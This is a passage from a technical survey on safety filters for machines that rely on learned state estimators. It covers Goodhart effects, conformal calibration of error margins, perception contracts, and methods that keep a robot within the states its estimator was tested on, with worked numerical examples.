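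Most of these theorems also assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. The car violates this assumption, since its network overestimates most when the true distance is smallest. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption and distinguish four outcomes as the threshold rises:

- With no Goodhart effect, the proxy stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum.
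- In the benign form, the proxy stops being informative but the goal still reaches its maximum.
- In the weak form, the goal stays below its maximum.
- In the strong form, the goal falls to its minimum.

If the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, the outcome is benign even when they depend on each other. The researchers also construct a strong case, in which large discrepancies tend to occur where the goal is low. With one choice of parameters, doubling an already high threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter of its previous value.

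The theorems in these papers describe how the quality of the typical option that passes a threshold changes as the threshold rises. A safety filter also has a threshold, but it stays fixed while a separate reward selects among the options that pass. The theorems do not cover this second selection.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang discuss systems that change their own future inputs and warn that tests on fixed data miss this effect. In a simple simulation, they compared 100,000 versions of a recommendation algorithm. The test measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, but it underestimated how strongly recommendations would change the user's preferences. The version with the best test score scored 986 on the true goal, while the best available version scored 56,539. They call the example suggestive rather than compelling.

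*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its proxy reward contains an astronomical amount of information about the true one. Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that developers of general-purpose AI can't tell in advance at what point further optimization will become harmful. Engineers with a safety filter don't know where their estimator will fail either, but they are in a somewhat better position because they can know where their test data end.

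### When the constraint is the proxy

A few papers address errors in a constraint. These errors can cause a regressional Goodhart effect even without a reward. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) considers strategies that must fit a budget. Even if each cost estimate is right on average, the strategies that pass the budget test are disproportionately those with underestimated costs. The same applies to clearances. If many routes have a true clearance of 0.45 m and the errors are spread evenly between −0.1 m and 0.1 m, a quarter of the routes pass a 0.5 m test, and the estimator overestimates the clearance of every route that passes, by 7.5 cm on average.

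The extremal version is also familiar to researchers who put learned models inside optimization problems. Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues (2022), in *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization*, warned that such a model's predictions can't be trusted at an optimized solution unless the solution resembles the training data. They found that only a few papers at the time took this into account. *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026) describes the same danger, that an optimizer will exploit regions the data represent poorly.

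The closest formal result to the filter's problem is a theorem by Thind and colleagues. In their example, a design has two settings, u and v, each between 0 and 1, and it is acceptable if u + v ≤ 1. The learned constraint leaves out u and only requires v ≤ 1. The engineers add a margin of 0.9, which covers the error in 90% of randomly chosen designs, so the constraint becomes v ≤ 0.1.

Every objective in the example favours a large v, so the optimizer always chooses v = 0.1. Objectives that also favour a small u lead to u = 0 and an acceptable design. The others favour a large u and lead to u = 1, so the total is 1.1, which is too high. The failure rate is therefore the share of objectives that favour a large u, and it can be anything from 0% to 100%. A margin that covers 99% of random designs reduces each violation from 0.1 to 0.01 but doesn't change this rate.

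Thind and colleagues saw the same effect in their experiments, which included designing pipes for a water network and choosing operating conditions for a chemical reactor. A margin that covered about 90% of random inputs covered as few as 17% of the optimizer's choices.

In the example with u and v, the data cover every possible design, so the optimizer never enters an untested region. The margin fails because it is large enough for most designs but not all, and some objectives lead the optimizer to the exceptions. If the margin were large enough at every point, as the MR-CBF theorem requires, there would be no exceptions to find.

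## Can an error margin be calibrated to hold for any controller?

Many recent designs set their margin by conformal prediction, which needs held-out data but no proof about the network. The guarantee requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the held-out data, but changing the margin changes how the machine drives and therefore which cases it encounters.

### The 341st of 400 scores

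Suppose the engineers record 400 test drives and write down the network's largest error in each. These numbers are the scores. The engineers want a margin that covers the largest error of the next drive with a probability of at least 85%, so they sort the scores from smallest to largest and calculate a position:

(400 + 1) × 0.85 = 340.85, rounded up to 341

The 341st smallest score is the margin.

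If the next drive is of the same kind as the other 400, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined order. The probability that it is no larger than the 341st score is therefore at least 341/401, or 85.04%. This argument doesn't require a formula for the network or errors that follow a bell curve, but it does require enough data. With 50 drives and a target of 99%, the margin would have to be the 51st score, which doesn't exist, so it would be infinite.

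Statisticians call this premise exchangeability, which means that reordering the scores does not change their joint probability. It holds for independent drives with the same controller towards the same kind of wall, but fails when 400 drives use a cautious controller and one uses a fast controller.

### How a new margin spoils its own calibration

The filter contains the margin, so changing the margin changes the drives. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh et al., 2026) describes this circular dependence, in which the margin determines the controller, the controller determines which states the system visits, and the errors in those states determine the margin.

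In the car with the faulty network, for example, the estimates are exact down to 3 m, and closer than that they are too high by 0.3 × (3 − d). The cautious drives never come within 3 m, so every score is zero and the calibrated margin is zero. The engineers install this margin, let the fast controller drive, and use the largest error from each round as the margin for the next.

| Round | Margin in use | Where the car ends up | Largest error |
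|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 m | 0.14 m | 0.86 m |
| 2 | 0.86 m | 1.37 m | 0.49 m |
| 3 | 0.49 m | 0.84 m | 0.65 m |
| 4 | 0.65 m | 1.07 m | 0.58 m |
| 5 | 0.58 m | 0.97 m | 0.61 m |

The car crosses the 1 m line in every odd round. A large margin keeps the car where the errors are small, so the next margin is too small. The margin settles at 0.6 m, but only after several rounds of unsafe driving.

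They may never settle. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues construct a machine whose position x must stay at zero or above, and whose motion model has the controls reversed. Under the model, a command u produces velocity u, but the actual velocity is −(1 + x)u, so the size of the model's error is (2 + x) times the size of the command. Every calibration run is safe because the command is always negative, which moves the machine away from the boundary.

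With a command of −1, runs of one second and starting points spread evenly between 0 and 1, the margin for 90% coverage is about 6.2. A CBF filter with γ = 1 then requires u ≥ 6.2 − x. Every permitted command is positive, and every run leaves the safe set within about an eighth of a second. A larger margin would make things worse, because the filter requires a command at least as large as the margin at the boundary, where the error is twice the command. In this example the state is known and the motion model is wrong, but the same circularity arises with a state estimator.

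*Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026) presents a filter for estimated states whose margin comes from the worst error in each calibration run. The proof avoids circularity by assuming that the calibration runs and the later run come from the same closed-loop process. But the finished filter can't produce the calibration runs, because it needs the margin first.

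### What the probability averages over

Calibrating each state separately, much as Scarbro and Mangal do for perception outputs, would remove the circular dependence between the margin and the controller. *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction* (Yang, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) does this for a simulated model racing car that estimates its position and heading from 64 laser readings. The method draws many noisy readings at each point on a grid of states and calibrates a margin for that point. It then takes the largest margin on the grid and adds an allowance for the gaps between points.

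The probability in this guarantee averages over sensor noise and not over states, so the margin holds wherever the car goes within the grid. To calibrate the margin, the engineers need a simulator or another source of readings for any state they choose.

The guarantee also weakens with every command. Yang and colleagues chose a coverage of 75%, and their bound for a run with m commands is 0.75^m, which is below 6% after ten commands. Their settings call for a new command at least every hundredth of a second, so the bound for a 30-second run is practically zero. In the simulation, 93 of 100 runs were safe, compared with 16 for a standard CBF filter. The margin helped, but the theorem does not explain such a high success rate.

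Other guarantees average over the states as well. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) had a drone find a landing pad with its camera. Their inverse perception contract is a second neural network that takes the drone's state and the pad's estimated position and outputs an ellipsoid that should contain the true position. They trained it on 5,000 measurements from preset flight paths. Their theorem limits how often the ellipsoid misses the true position, on average over measurements from the same distribution as the training data.

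In manually flown tests, the ellipsoid missed 0.19% of the time. Most of the estimation error came from a delay between the camera and the motion-capture system. When the researchers lengthened this delay beyond its value in the training data, the miss rate rose to as much as 11.05%.

A subtler problem is that the landing program selects the measurements it acts on. It lands only if the ellipsoid is small enough to fit inside the target zone, and otherwise flies to a new position and measures again. This worked in all ten trials, while a version that treated every estimate as correct failed in nine. But suppose 0.2% of all ellipsoids miss, and the drone accepts only the smallest 2%. If all the misses are among those, one landing in ten goes wrong even though the overall miss rate is still 0.2%.

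Researchers have also tried to correct the average for a new controller. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) calibrates a motion predictor separately in each region of the state space, then widens each region's margin because a new controller can still change which states occur within it. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) shows that, when a motion model's errors change gradually, the possible loss of coverage depends on how densely the calibration points surround the current state. Another option is to give more weight to calibration cases that the new controller makes more common, but *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that these weights are hard to work out in practice, especially when the data have many dimensions. The engineers have no data to group or reweight for the strip between 1 m and 3 m from the wall.

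### Scoring whole rooms

In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) made the margin independent of the planner, the program that chooses the robot's path. Their four-legged robot has to cross an 8 m by 8 m room without hitting any chairs. A pre-trained network called 3DETR draws a box around each chair it detects. These boxes can be too small or misplaced, so the method enlarges every box by the same margin on each side.

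To find the margin, the researchers simulated 400 rooms with one to five chairs each. In each room, they ran the network from the same 2,000 sampled robot configurations and calculated the smallest margin by which the boxes had to be enlarged to contain every visible chair in all 2,000 cases. They used this worst-case margin as the room's score, then applied conformal prediction to the 400 scores to get a single margin.

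Suppose that in a room a margin of 2 cm is enough for 1,900 configurations, but another 100, all close to one chair, need 70 cm. If we calibrate by averaging over configurations, 2 cm is sufficient 95% of the time. But with a planner that tends to pass close to that chair, 2 cm would be too small far more than 5% of the time. The room's score is 70 cm, the largest margin any configuration needs, whatever path the robot takes.

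Each calibration case is now a room rather than an image. Exchangeability then requires only that the new room come from the same source as the 400 calibration rooms, and the planner doesn't affect where the room comes from.

The plain conformal guarantee also averages over possible sets of calibration rooms, so an unlucky set of 400 could give a margin that covers only 80% of new rooms. Dixit and colleagues wanted 99% confidence that the margin from their own set would cover at least 85% of new rooms, so they had to set it at roughly the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st.

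The resulting margin was 0.73 m, compared with 0.02 m for a calibration that averaged over states. (An appendix gives 0.75 m and 0.05 m for the simulations.) With an extra 0.73 m on every side of every chair, much of the room would seem blocked. The robot therefore combines its views as it walks, treating a spot as occupied only if it lies inside the enlarged boxes in every view so far. If the boxes contain the chairs in each view, their overlap is a smaller blocked area that still contains the chairs.

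This shrinking step depends on the room-wide guarantee because a single view that misses part of a chair removes that part from the map for good. If a margin held for 85% of views and its failures were independent, the chance of it holding for ten views in a row would be only about 20%.

The robot had no collisions in 100 new simulated rooms, though it reached its goal slightly less often than with the other methods. The researchers also tried using some of their rooms to improve the network before calibrating it. With 200 rooms for improvement and 200 for calibration, the margin was 0.64 m and the robot reached the goal in 94% of trials. With 300 for improvement and 100 for calibration, the margin grew to 0.93 m and the success rate fell to 76%.

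### Thirty real rooms

Dixit and colleagues then ran the robot in 30 arrangements of real chairs, once with each margin per arrangement. With the 0.73 m margin, the robot was safe in 90% of the arrangements. With the 0.02 m margin, it misclassified part of a chair as free space in every trial and collided in half of them. The paths were similar in length with both margins.

The larger margin was clearly better, but 30 trials are too few to confirm a safety rate of 85%. If 27 of 30 trials are safe, the true rate could plausibly be from about 73% to 98%. The real rooms also weren't drawn from the calibration distribution, since they contained four to eight chairs and the simulated rooms had at most five. The good result is evidence that the margin tolerates some change in the rooms, which the theorem does not guarantee.

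### A change of planner

The planner weighs the path so far against the remaining path to the goal. To test whether the margin is independent of the planner, the researchers multiplied the weight of the remaining path by ten. They measured the closed-loop shift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between the states the robot visited and the states sampled for calibration.

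| Calibration | Weight on remaining path | Measured shift | Trials with a missed obstacle | Trials with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged over states | 1 | 2.09 | 54% | 14% |
| Averaged over states | 10 | 2.72 | 64% | 2% |
| Worst state in each room | 1 | 1.48 | 0% | 0% |
| Worst state in each room | 10 | 2.04 | 2% | 0% |

The main text says that a larger shift leads to higher collision rates for the state-averaged margin, but the table shows the opposite. As the shift grew, the robot missed more obstacles, yet its collision rate fell from 14% to 2%.

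If each row covers 100 rooms, as in the main simulation, the fall from 14 to 2 collisions is unlikely to be chance, while the difference between 54 and 64 missed obstacles easily could be. A missed chair causes a collision only if the robot walks into it, and the new setting may have produced paths that happened to avoid the missed chairs, though the paper doesn't investigate this.

The table supports the claim that changing one number in a planner can greatly change the safety of a system with a state-averaged margin, and that nobody can tell in advance whether the system will become more or less safe. It also supports the room-based margin, which kept missed obstacles far below the permitted 15%. The first and last rows have nearly the same shift, 2.04 and 2.09, but the robot missed obstacles in 2% of trials with one margin and 54% with the other, so the size of the shift can't explain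 the difference.

### What "any planner" covers

Dixit and colleagues say their margin works with any safe planner. Strictly, the claim covers only planners that keep to the 2,000 sampled configurations, as their own did, because checking every possible state would be infeasible. Extending the margin to the states in between would require an argument about how smoothly the error varies, as in proofs that rely on dense sampling.

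In the real tests, the robot's state consisted of its position and velocity. It did not include the camera's tilt, so a filter that brakes hard could still tilt the camera and produce views that were not in the calibration data.

The proof also assumes that the robot's position is known. In the real tests, the robot estimated its position from camera images and motion sensors, and the calibration did not cover errors in this estimate. If the estimate drifts by half a metre, the robot will compute the wrong location for a correctly detected chair.

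The obstacles must stand still, because the robot combines views from different moments. If someone moves a chair, the overlap of the old and new boxes may not contain it. New rooms must also resemble the calibration rooms, so a margin calibrated in rooms with chairs may not hold in a warehouse with glass partitions. The 85% is an average over rooms, so the robot may make the same mistake every day in a room where the margin is too small.

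For the car, the equivalent would be to photograph 400 walls from every distance the filter allows and score each wall by the network's worst error. That would give a margin that holds for any controller, but the engineers would need photographs taken between 1 m and 3 m, which they lack.

### Updating the policy and the margin in turn

Some systems have no fixed worst case to measure, because people or other robots react to what the machine does. If a car speeds up, a pedestrian may decide not to cross. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) has the robot alternate between planning its path and recalibrating its predictions of how people will respond to that path. The method performed well in simulated crowds. But this kind of method guarantees safety only once the plan and the margin stop changing, which may never happen.

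Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, aim for safety in every round. The car starts with a margin so large that everyone accepts it as safe. It drives many times with that margin, while the researchers record how far the pedestrian strays from the predicted path. Conformal prediction gives the margin q that would have been enough for those drives. The next margin also has to allow for the pedestrian's reaction to the new policy:

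next margin ≥ q + κ × |next margin − current margin|

Here κ limits how much the prediction error can grow for each metre by which the margin changes. It combines two sensitivities: how strongly the margin affects the car's plan, and how strongly the plan affects the pedestrian. If q is smaller than the current margin, the smallest solution is

next margin = (q + κ × current margin) / (1 + κ)

If q is larger, the margin has to grow, and the formula for this case requires κ < 1. The proof that the margins converge requires κ < 1/3.

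The same rule would prevent the unsafe rounds in the example of the car and the wall. Each extra metre of margin there reduces the largest error by 0.43 m, so κ is 0.43. With a starting margin of 1.5 m, the car ends up 2.29 m from the wall and its largest error is 0.21 m. The rule then gives a margin of (0.21 + 0.43 × 1.5) / 1.43 = 0.6 m, and the car approaches the 1 m line without crossing it.

But this calculation used the network's errors below 3 m to find κ. If the engineers had guessed that κ was 0.2, the next margin would have been 0.43 m and the car would have ended up 0.76 m from the wall. If they had estimated κ from drives with margins above 2 m, they would have found no errors and concluded that κ was zero. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues let engineers estimate the sensitivities from data, but the guarantee holds only if the estimates are high enough.

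The method was tested in two simulations with a target of 90% coverage. In the simulation with the pedestrian, the margin shrank and settled near 0.78 m, and coverage stayed at the target. Recalibrating without the allowance for κ caused coverage to fall almost to zero in the early rounds, though it recovered later. Two methods that calibrated only once ended with margins of about 0.54 m and coverage near zero.

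In the other simulation, a drone flew among five others. It started with a margin of 8 m, and the first round gave a q of about 1.31 m. With κ = 0.6, the next margin was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 = 3.82 m, and by round five it was about 1 m. The drone's reward rose from 1.6 to 2.68. The margin settled even though a κ of 0.6 is outside the range for which the researchers proved convergence. All the methods they compared avoided every collision, including those without a valid guarantee. The researchers attribute this to the other drones, which had learned to avoid collisions. This simulation shows that the method can shrink an unnecessarily large margin, but not that it prevents accidents.

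In 2026, the group extended the method to CBF filters with an imperfect motion model, and *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies a similar correction when several agents update their margins. No one seems to have applied the rule to the error of a state estimator. The pedestrian study used 1,000 drives per round, and calibrating an estimator's error margin the same way would require recording the true state on each drive.

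### Calibration data for new surroundings

A margin that holds for any controller can still fail when the surroundings change. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) address this problem for a simulated vehicle that must avoid two others in a corridor. They assume that some observable quantity, such as traffic density or visibility, indicates how the surroundings have changed. They train a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to learn how prediction errors depend on this quantity. In operation, the vehicle measures the quantity, generates matching artificial calibration scores, and uses them to set its margin, with an added allowance for the difference between artificial and real scores.

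The researchers created ten versions of the corridor in which the other vehicles drifted sideways by different amounts, and trained the model on every second one. Four of the five unseen versions had drift amounts between those used in training, and one was just outside that range. With the further allowance, the method met its 90% coverage target in all ten versions, with almost no collisions. With a single fixed calibration, collisions were frequent when the vehicle planned its whole route at the start. They were rarer when it replanned at every step, even where the margin no longer covered the errors.

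Rahaman and colleagues estimate the size of the allowance from a few real observations of the new surroundings or, if they have none, from the most similar surroundings they have data for. They leave shifts caused by the vehicle's own behaviour to future work.

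## Can the system be kept where the estimator has been tested?

If nobody knows how wrong the network is below 3 m, the filter can simply keep the car out of that strip. For a car that can set its speed at once, this takes one change to the rule. With 3 m in place of the 1 m limit, it becomes

v ≤ d̂ − 3.2

Beyond 3 m the error is at most 0.2 m, so the speed never exceeds d − 3 and the car never gets closer than 3 m. The certificate's premise then holds wherever the car goes, whatever the nominal controller commands. The drawback is that the car can't use 2 m of space that is safe.

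Most machines can't stop instantly, and the region where their estimator was tested rarely has a straight edge that can be written as a formula. Researchers have mostly studied the related problem of keeping a learned controller or motion model close to its training data. Much of that work also applies to state estimators.

### One step ahead is not enough

Suppose the car can brake at no more than 5 m/s². The network's accuracy depends only on distance, so every state beyond 3 m counts as tested, whatever the speed. An obvious rule forbids any command that would put the car in an untested state when the next image arrives, a tenth of a second later.

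At 4 m from the wall and 5 m/s, the next image comes at about 3.5 m, which satisfies the rule. But the car needs 2.5 m to stop from that speed, so even full braking from 4 m would leave it 1.5 m from the wall, outside the tested region. To stay inside, it had to start braking at 5.5 m, when the edge of the region was still half a second away.

Looking further ahead helps, but no fixed number of steps is always enough. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) proves this with a small example. In a version with nine squares numbered from −4 to 4, a player starts at 0, and someone records the moves. If the player goes left, they keep stepping left until they reach −4 and then stay there. If they go right, they keep stepping right until they reach 4 and then try one of a hundred different moves at random. Each combination of square and move makes up 10% of the record, except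 for the hundred moves at square 4, which make up 0.1% each.

A planner earns a reward for moving right, may use only combinations that make up at least 5% of the record, and looks four moves ahead. The first four steps to the right all qualify, so it takes the first one. The record contains no step back from square 1, and every move available at square 4 is too rare to qualify. The planner would have detected this trap by looking five moves ahead, but would miss it again on a longer track. Kang and colleagues note that planners of this kind often look only 10 or 20 steps ahead.

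### The rarest point on the best path

Their solution is a function G that scores each action by where it can lead. Let P(s, a) be the density of the training data at state s and action a, so that −log P is large for unfamiliar combinations. G is a Lyapunov density model if it meets two conditions:

G(s, a) ≥ −log P(s, a)

G(s, a) ≥ G(s′, a′) for at least one action a′ in the next state s′

Under the first condition, a low G means that the current action is familiar. The second guarantees that some next action has a G no higher than the current one. A system that starts below a chosen threshold can therefore stay below it forever, and every state and action along the way is familiar. Control barrier functions rely on the same kind of argument, but use distance from a hazard instead of data density.

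Many functions meet both conditions. The least restrictive one is

G(s₀, a₀) = min over later actions of [ max over t ≥ 0 of −log P(s_t, a_t) ]

It takes the best future path and returns the lowest data density on it. On the nine squares, stepping left from 0 scores −log 0.1 = 2.3, because the player can walk to −4 and stay there using well-recorded moves. Stepping right scores −log 0.001 = 6.9, because every path ends at square 4. Any threshold between the two scores rules out the step to the right.

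Kang and colleagues compute G by starting from −log P and repeatedly replacing each value with the larger of its own −log P and the lowest G available in the next state. In the squares example, the value 6.9 moves back from square 4 by one square per round and reaches the first step after four rounds. For larger problems, they train a neural network on recorded transitions, much as in reinforcement learning. This method needs no equations of motion, unlike the robust synthesis that keeps a linear system near its data.

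The threshold still has to be converted into an estimation error. The error formula from Dean and colleagues does this for an estimator that averages over similar images. By that formula, nine training images within 10 cm were just enough for a margin of 0.2 m. No such conversion exists for a deep network, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that being close to the data does not guarantee an accurate model.

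In simulated tests on a one-legged hopping robot, a lunar lander and the control of a patient's blood sugar, a planner using a learned motion model did better with the Lyapunov density model than with a plain density limit, a limit on the disagreement among five motion models, or no limit. The hopper's behaviour depended heavily on the threshold. With a loose threshold it fell over, with a medium one it hopped to its target, and with a strict one it stood still, which kept it in familiar states but did not get it to the target.

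The comparison somewhat favours the new method. The planners looked only one step ahead, which is where a plain density limit is weakest. For the hopper and the lander, the researchers also manually marked the states in which a run had ended early as rare, which gave the Lyapunov density model some direct information about failures. They measured failures rather than how familiar the visited states were, reasoning that the data contained few failing states.

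### Learning the boundary from safe demonstrations

*In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter that is built from camera images and needs only recordings of safe behaviour. An encoder network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the latent state. A second network learns how commands change the latent state, and a third learns a barrier function B, which should be positive at the demonstrated states and negative elsewhere.

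The recordings contain no negative examples, so the researchers generate them. They train a model to predict which actions the demonstrator would take in a given state, pick actions to which it assigns low probability, and simulate each for one time step. The resulting states lie just outside the data. Training also pushes B to satisfy the CBF condition for every demonstrated action. The finished filter solves the usual quadratic program in the latent space, and the whole calculation takes less than 5 milliseconds.

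In one test, a round robot had to cross a 10 m room with a square obstacle in the middle, using overhead images. The training data were 5,000 random two-second movements without a collision. In the other test, a car with a forward-facing camera drove around a corridor with four right-angled turns. The training data were 450 five-second clips of a person driving, and the nominal controller drove straight ahead at 3.5 m/s.

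| Filter | Room: time in violation | Room: intervention | Corridor: time in collision | Corridor: intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.72% | 0 | 81.00% | 0 |
| Disagreement among models, best threshold | 42.88% | 52.7 | 78.60% | 42.8 |
| Likelihood of the action, strictest threshold | 2.48% | 189.1 | 8.78% | 750.8 |
| In-distribution barrier function | 0.28% | 109.2 | 1.56% | 278.1 |

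"Intervention" is the sum of the squared changes to the commands. The barrier function kept both machines safer than the likelihood filter while changing the commands much less, even though the likelihood filter had access to the true state. However, the two simpler filters were handicapped because they let the original command through unchanged when none of 200 random actions passed their test.

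Castañeda and colleagues acknowledge that their training enforces the barrier conditions only at individual data points, so nothing guarantees that the system stays near the data. They also used collisions as a proxy for entering unfamiliar states. That works when every demonstration is safe, but we can't tell from the results how often the system entered unfamiliar states without colliding.

### Plans that stay in a trusted domain

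*Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2022) presents a method with an explicit limit on estimation error. The method plans the whole route beforehand and accepts a route only if the machine will stay where its perception works, even after estimation errors have pushed it off course.

A neural network estimates the quantities visible in a single image, such as a car's position and heading. An observer then combines these estimates with a motion model to work out the rest, such as speed. The trusted domain consists of the states where the network has training data and where both the controller and the observer provably correct their own errors. The researchers use separate validation data to estimate a limit on the network's error within this domain. Their statistical method makes the limit high enough with a chosen probability,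 but strictly only as the number of samples goes to infinity.

The planner then needs to know how far the machine can stray from a planned route. In simplified form, the gap between plan and machine obeys

rate of change of gap ≤ −λ × gap + L × estimation error

where λ is how quickly the controller closes the gap and L is how strongly a wrong estimate disturbs it. With λ = 2 and L = 1 per second and an estimation error of at most 0.2 m, the gap settles at no more than 0.1 m. The planner draws a tube of that width around each candidate route and discards the route if any part of the tube touches an obstacle or leaves the trusted domain. It also checks that the estimates themselves, which may be another 0.2 m off, stay where the controller and observer work.

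In simulation, the car's final deviation from the plan averaged 17.5% of its initial deviation when the planner took the trusted domain into account, and 17 times the initial deviation when it didn't. The standard deviation in the second case was about 80, so a few disastrous runs probably account for much of that average. The corresponding figures for a simulated quadrotor were 15% and 39 times. Ignoring the domain did not affect how well a robot arm followed the plan, although its estimates were worse.

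The training data partly explain the good results. Chou and colleagues sampled 250,000 images evenly over the car's positions and over headings up to 60° to either side, whereas Dean and Recht's car lacked data for unusual headings. Sampling this evenly is much more laborious on a real road than in a simulator, where it is easy.

### A contract for landing an aircraft

In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) analyse systems whose estimation error varies with the state. Their main example is an aircraft that uses camera images to estimate its position relative to a runway as it descends along a 3° slope from 2,300 m away.

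A perception contract assigns each true state a set of estimates that the perception software might output there. The set is a ball whose centre and radius both vary with the state, so the contract can allow for larger errors far from the runway. The set must contain the software's actual estimates for every state and lighting condition under consideration, and the aircraft must land safely even with the worst estimates in the set.

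The proof works only if the contract covers every state that the aircraft can reach, and those states depend on the estimates. Li and colleagues concede that this looks circular, but they reply that the contract can start from a very rough overestimate of the reachable states, and the analysis then proves a much tighter bound.

The car with the 3 m limit is a small example. The engineers' contract covers every distance from 3 m to 10 m and allows errors of up to 0.2 m. As long as the estimates meet the contract, the rule v ≤ d̂ − 3.2 keeps the car at 3 m or more. So the car can't reach a state outside the contract unless the error has already exceeded 0.2 m at a distance the contract covers.

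If the proof fails, the algorithm narrows the range of lighting conditions until the proof succeeds or it finds a case where the landing violates its requirement. The algorithm found a range in which the landing is provably safe, and identified a low sun as a condition that can cause a violation. It also found safe conditions for a simulated drone flying through a series of gates.

The weak point is how the researchers check the software against the contract. They sample states and lighting conditions and fit the radius so that it covers a chosen share of the samples. To be 99% sure that the true share is at most two percentage points lower, they need about 5,760 samples by their formula, which strictly applies only to samples that were not also used for the fitting. The safety proof then assumes that the contract always holds. If it fails for 3% of samples and those are all at one point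 on the approach, every landing passes through that point.

### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

More recent filters work inside a world model and try to avoid known hazards and unfamiliar situations together. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, a filter called UNISafe scores each imagined step with

safety score = min{ known safety, κ × (threshold − uncertainty) }

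where κ is a scaling constant. The score is negative if the model predicts a failure or if it is too uncertain about the step. The filter then calculates how low the score must fall on the best future path, and overrides the nominal controller if that value gets too low. A robot that is heading for an unfamiliar situation it can no longer avoid therefore counts as unsafe, which solves the problem of looking only one step ahead.

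Five or ten small networks, each trained to predict the next latent state, are used to measure uncertainty. If they all predict a wide spread of outcomes, the process itself is random. If each predicts a narrow spread but their predictions disagree, they lack training data, and only this disagreement counts toward the uncertainty measure. Conformal prediction uses held-out recordings to set the threshold on disagreement. This limits how often the filter flags familiar steps as unfamiliar, but it doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar steps the filter catches, because nobody has a representative sample of those.

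In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The researchers ran each filter 1,000 times.

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded | Ran out of time | Commands overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Trained on successes only | 28% | 71% | 1% | 13.5% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% | 37.7% |

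With blocks of varying size, weight and friction, UNISafe reduced the failure rate from 52% to 22% but overrode more than a third of the commands. With the other two filters, the failure rate stayed above 45%. In a Jenga test on a real robot arm, the researchers replayed 50 recorded sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with a filter that considered only known failures.

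UNISafe scores actions by their average outcome, which can be too optimistic when the same action may end well or badly. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, plan for the worst plausible outcome instead. They train an adversary to alter the model's predictions to cause a failure, but limit it to outcomes that resemble the training data. Without this limit, the adversary could generate impossible accidents and the filter would block everything. In a simulated car whose steering reversed at random, failures fell to 3.8%, from 11.4% with a filter that used average outcomes. On a real robot arm, failures fell from 44% to 13%. *When World Models Lie* (2026) instead adjusts the filter's caution during operation, according to how far the model's recent predictions were from what the robot then observed.

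### When staying safe means leaving the data

A system may be unable to stay within the states that are both safe and tested, even when there are many of them. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a system that spirals outwards unless a controller pushes it back. If the data come from random commands centred on zero, the commands in the data are too weak to hold the system anywhere except in a tiny region around the centre. If the data come from a noisy controller that stabilizes the system, it can be kept within most of the densely covered region. Engineers can therefore enlarge the usable region by collecting data with a controller that can stabilize the system.

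That won't help if something outside the machine moves. If the wall is really the back of a reversing lorry, the distance will drop below 3 m even though the car has stopped. The two constraints can also conflict at a single moment, when each permits some commands but no command satisfies both. For example, avoiding a pillar might require a turn of at least 0.5 radians per second when the estimator has been tested only up to 0.3.

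UNISafe describes a version of this conflict in a simulated car that always drives at 1 m/s and has to avoid an obstacle in the middle of a small square. After a successful swerve, the car often leaves the square, where there are no training data. A strict filter would count this as a failure, so the researchers tracked the car's true position during training and dropped the penalty for uncertainty outside the square. This was reasonable because they knew that nothing outside the square was dangerous, but engineers usually don't know this about an untested region.

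The conflict is worse in emergencies. Suppose the test drives never braked harder than 2 m/s², although the brakes can manage 8 m/s². The car is travelling at 5 m/s when a pedestrian steps out 4 m ahead. Braking at 2 m/s², the car would hit the pedestrian at 3 m/s. Full braking would stop it in 1.6 m, but would tip the camera further forward than in any test drive.

Full braking is clearly right here, and once the brakes are fully on, a wrong distance estimate does no harm as long as the filter keeps them on. Swerving around the pedestrian is riskier, because the car has to know where the pedestrian is throughout the manoeuvre. The car could avoid the conflict altogether by driving at no more than 4 m/s wherever someone might step out at that distance, so that familiar braking would be enough.

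A filter with both constraints therefore needs a rule for choosing between them. In UNISafe, a crash and an unfamiliar state both produce a negative score, and if every action leads to one or the other, the constant κ affects which one the backup policy chooses. Kang and colleagues fall back on the action that their learned policy rates as most familiar, which in the pedestrian's case could mean gentle braking. It seems better to relax the familiarity constraint before the safety constraint, and to plan separately for what the machine should do once it leaves the tested region.

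### Few examples near the hazard

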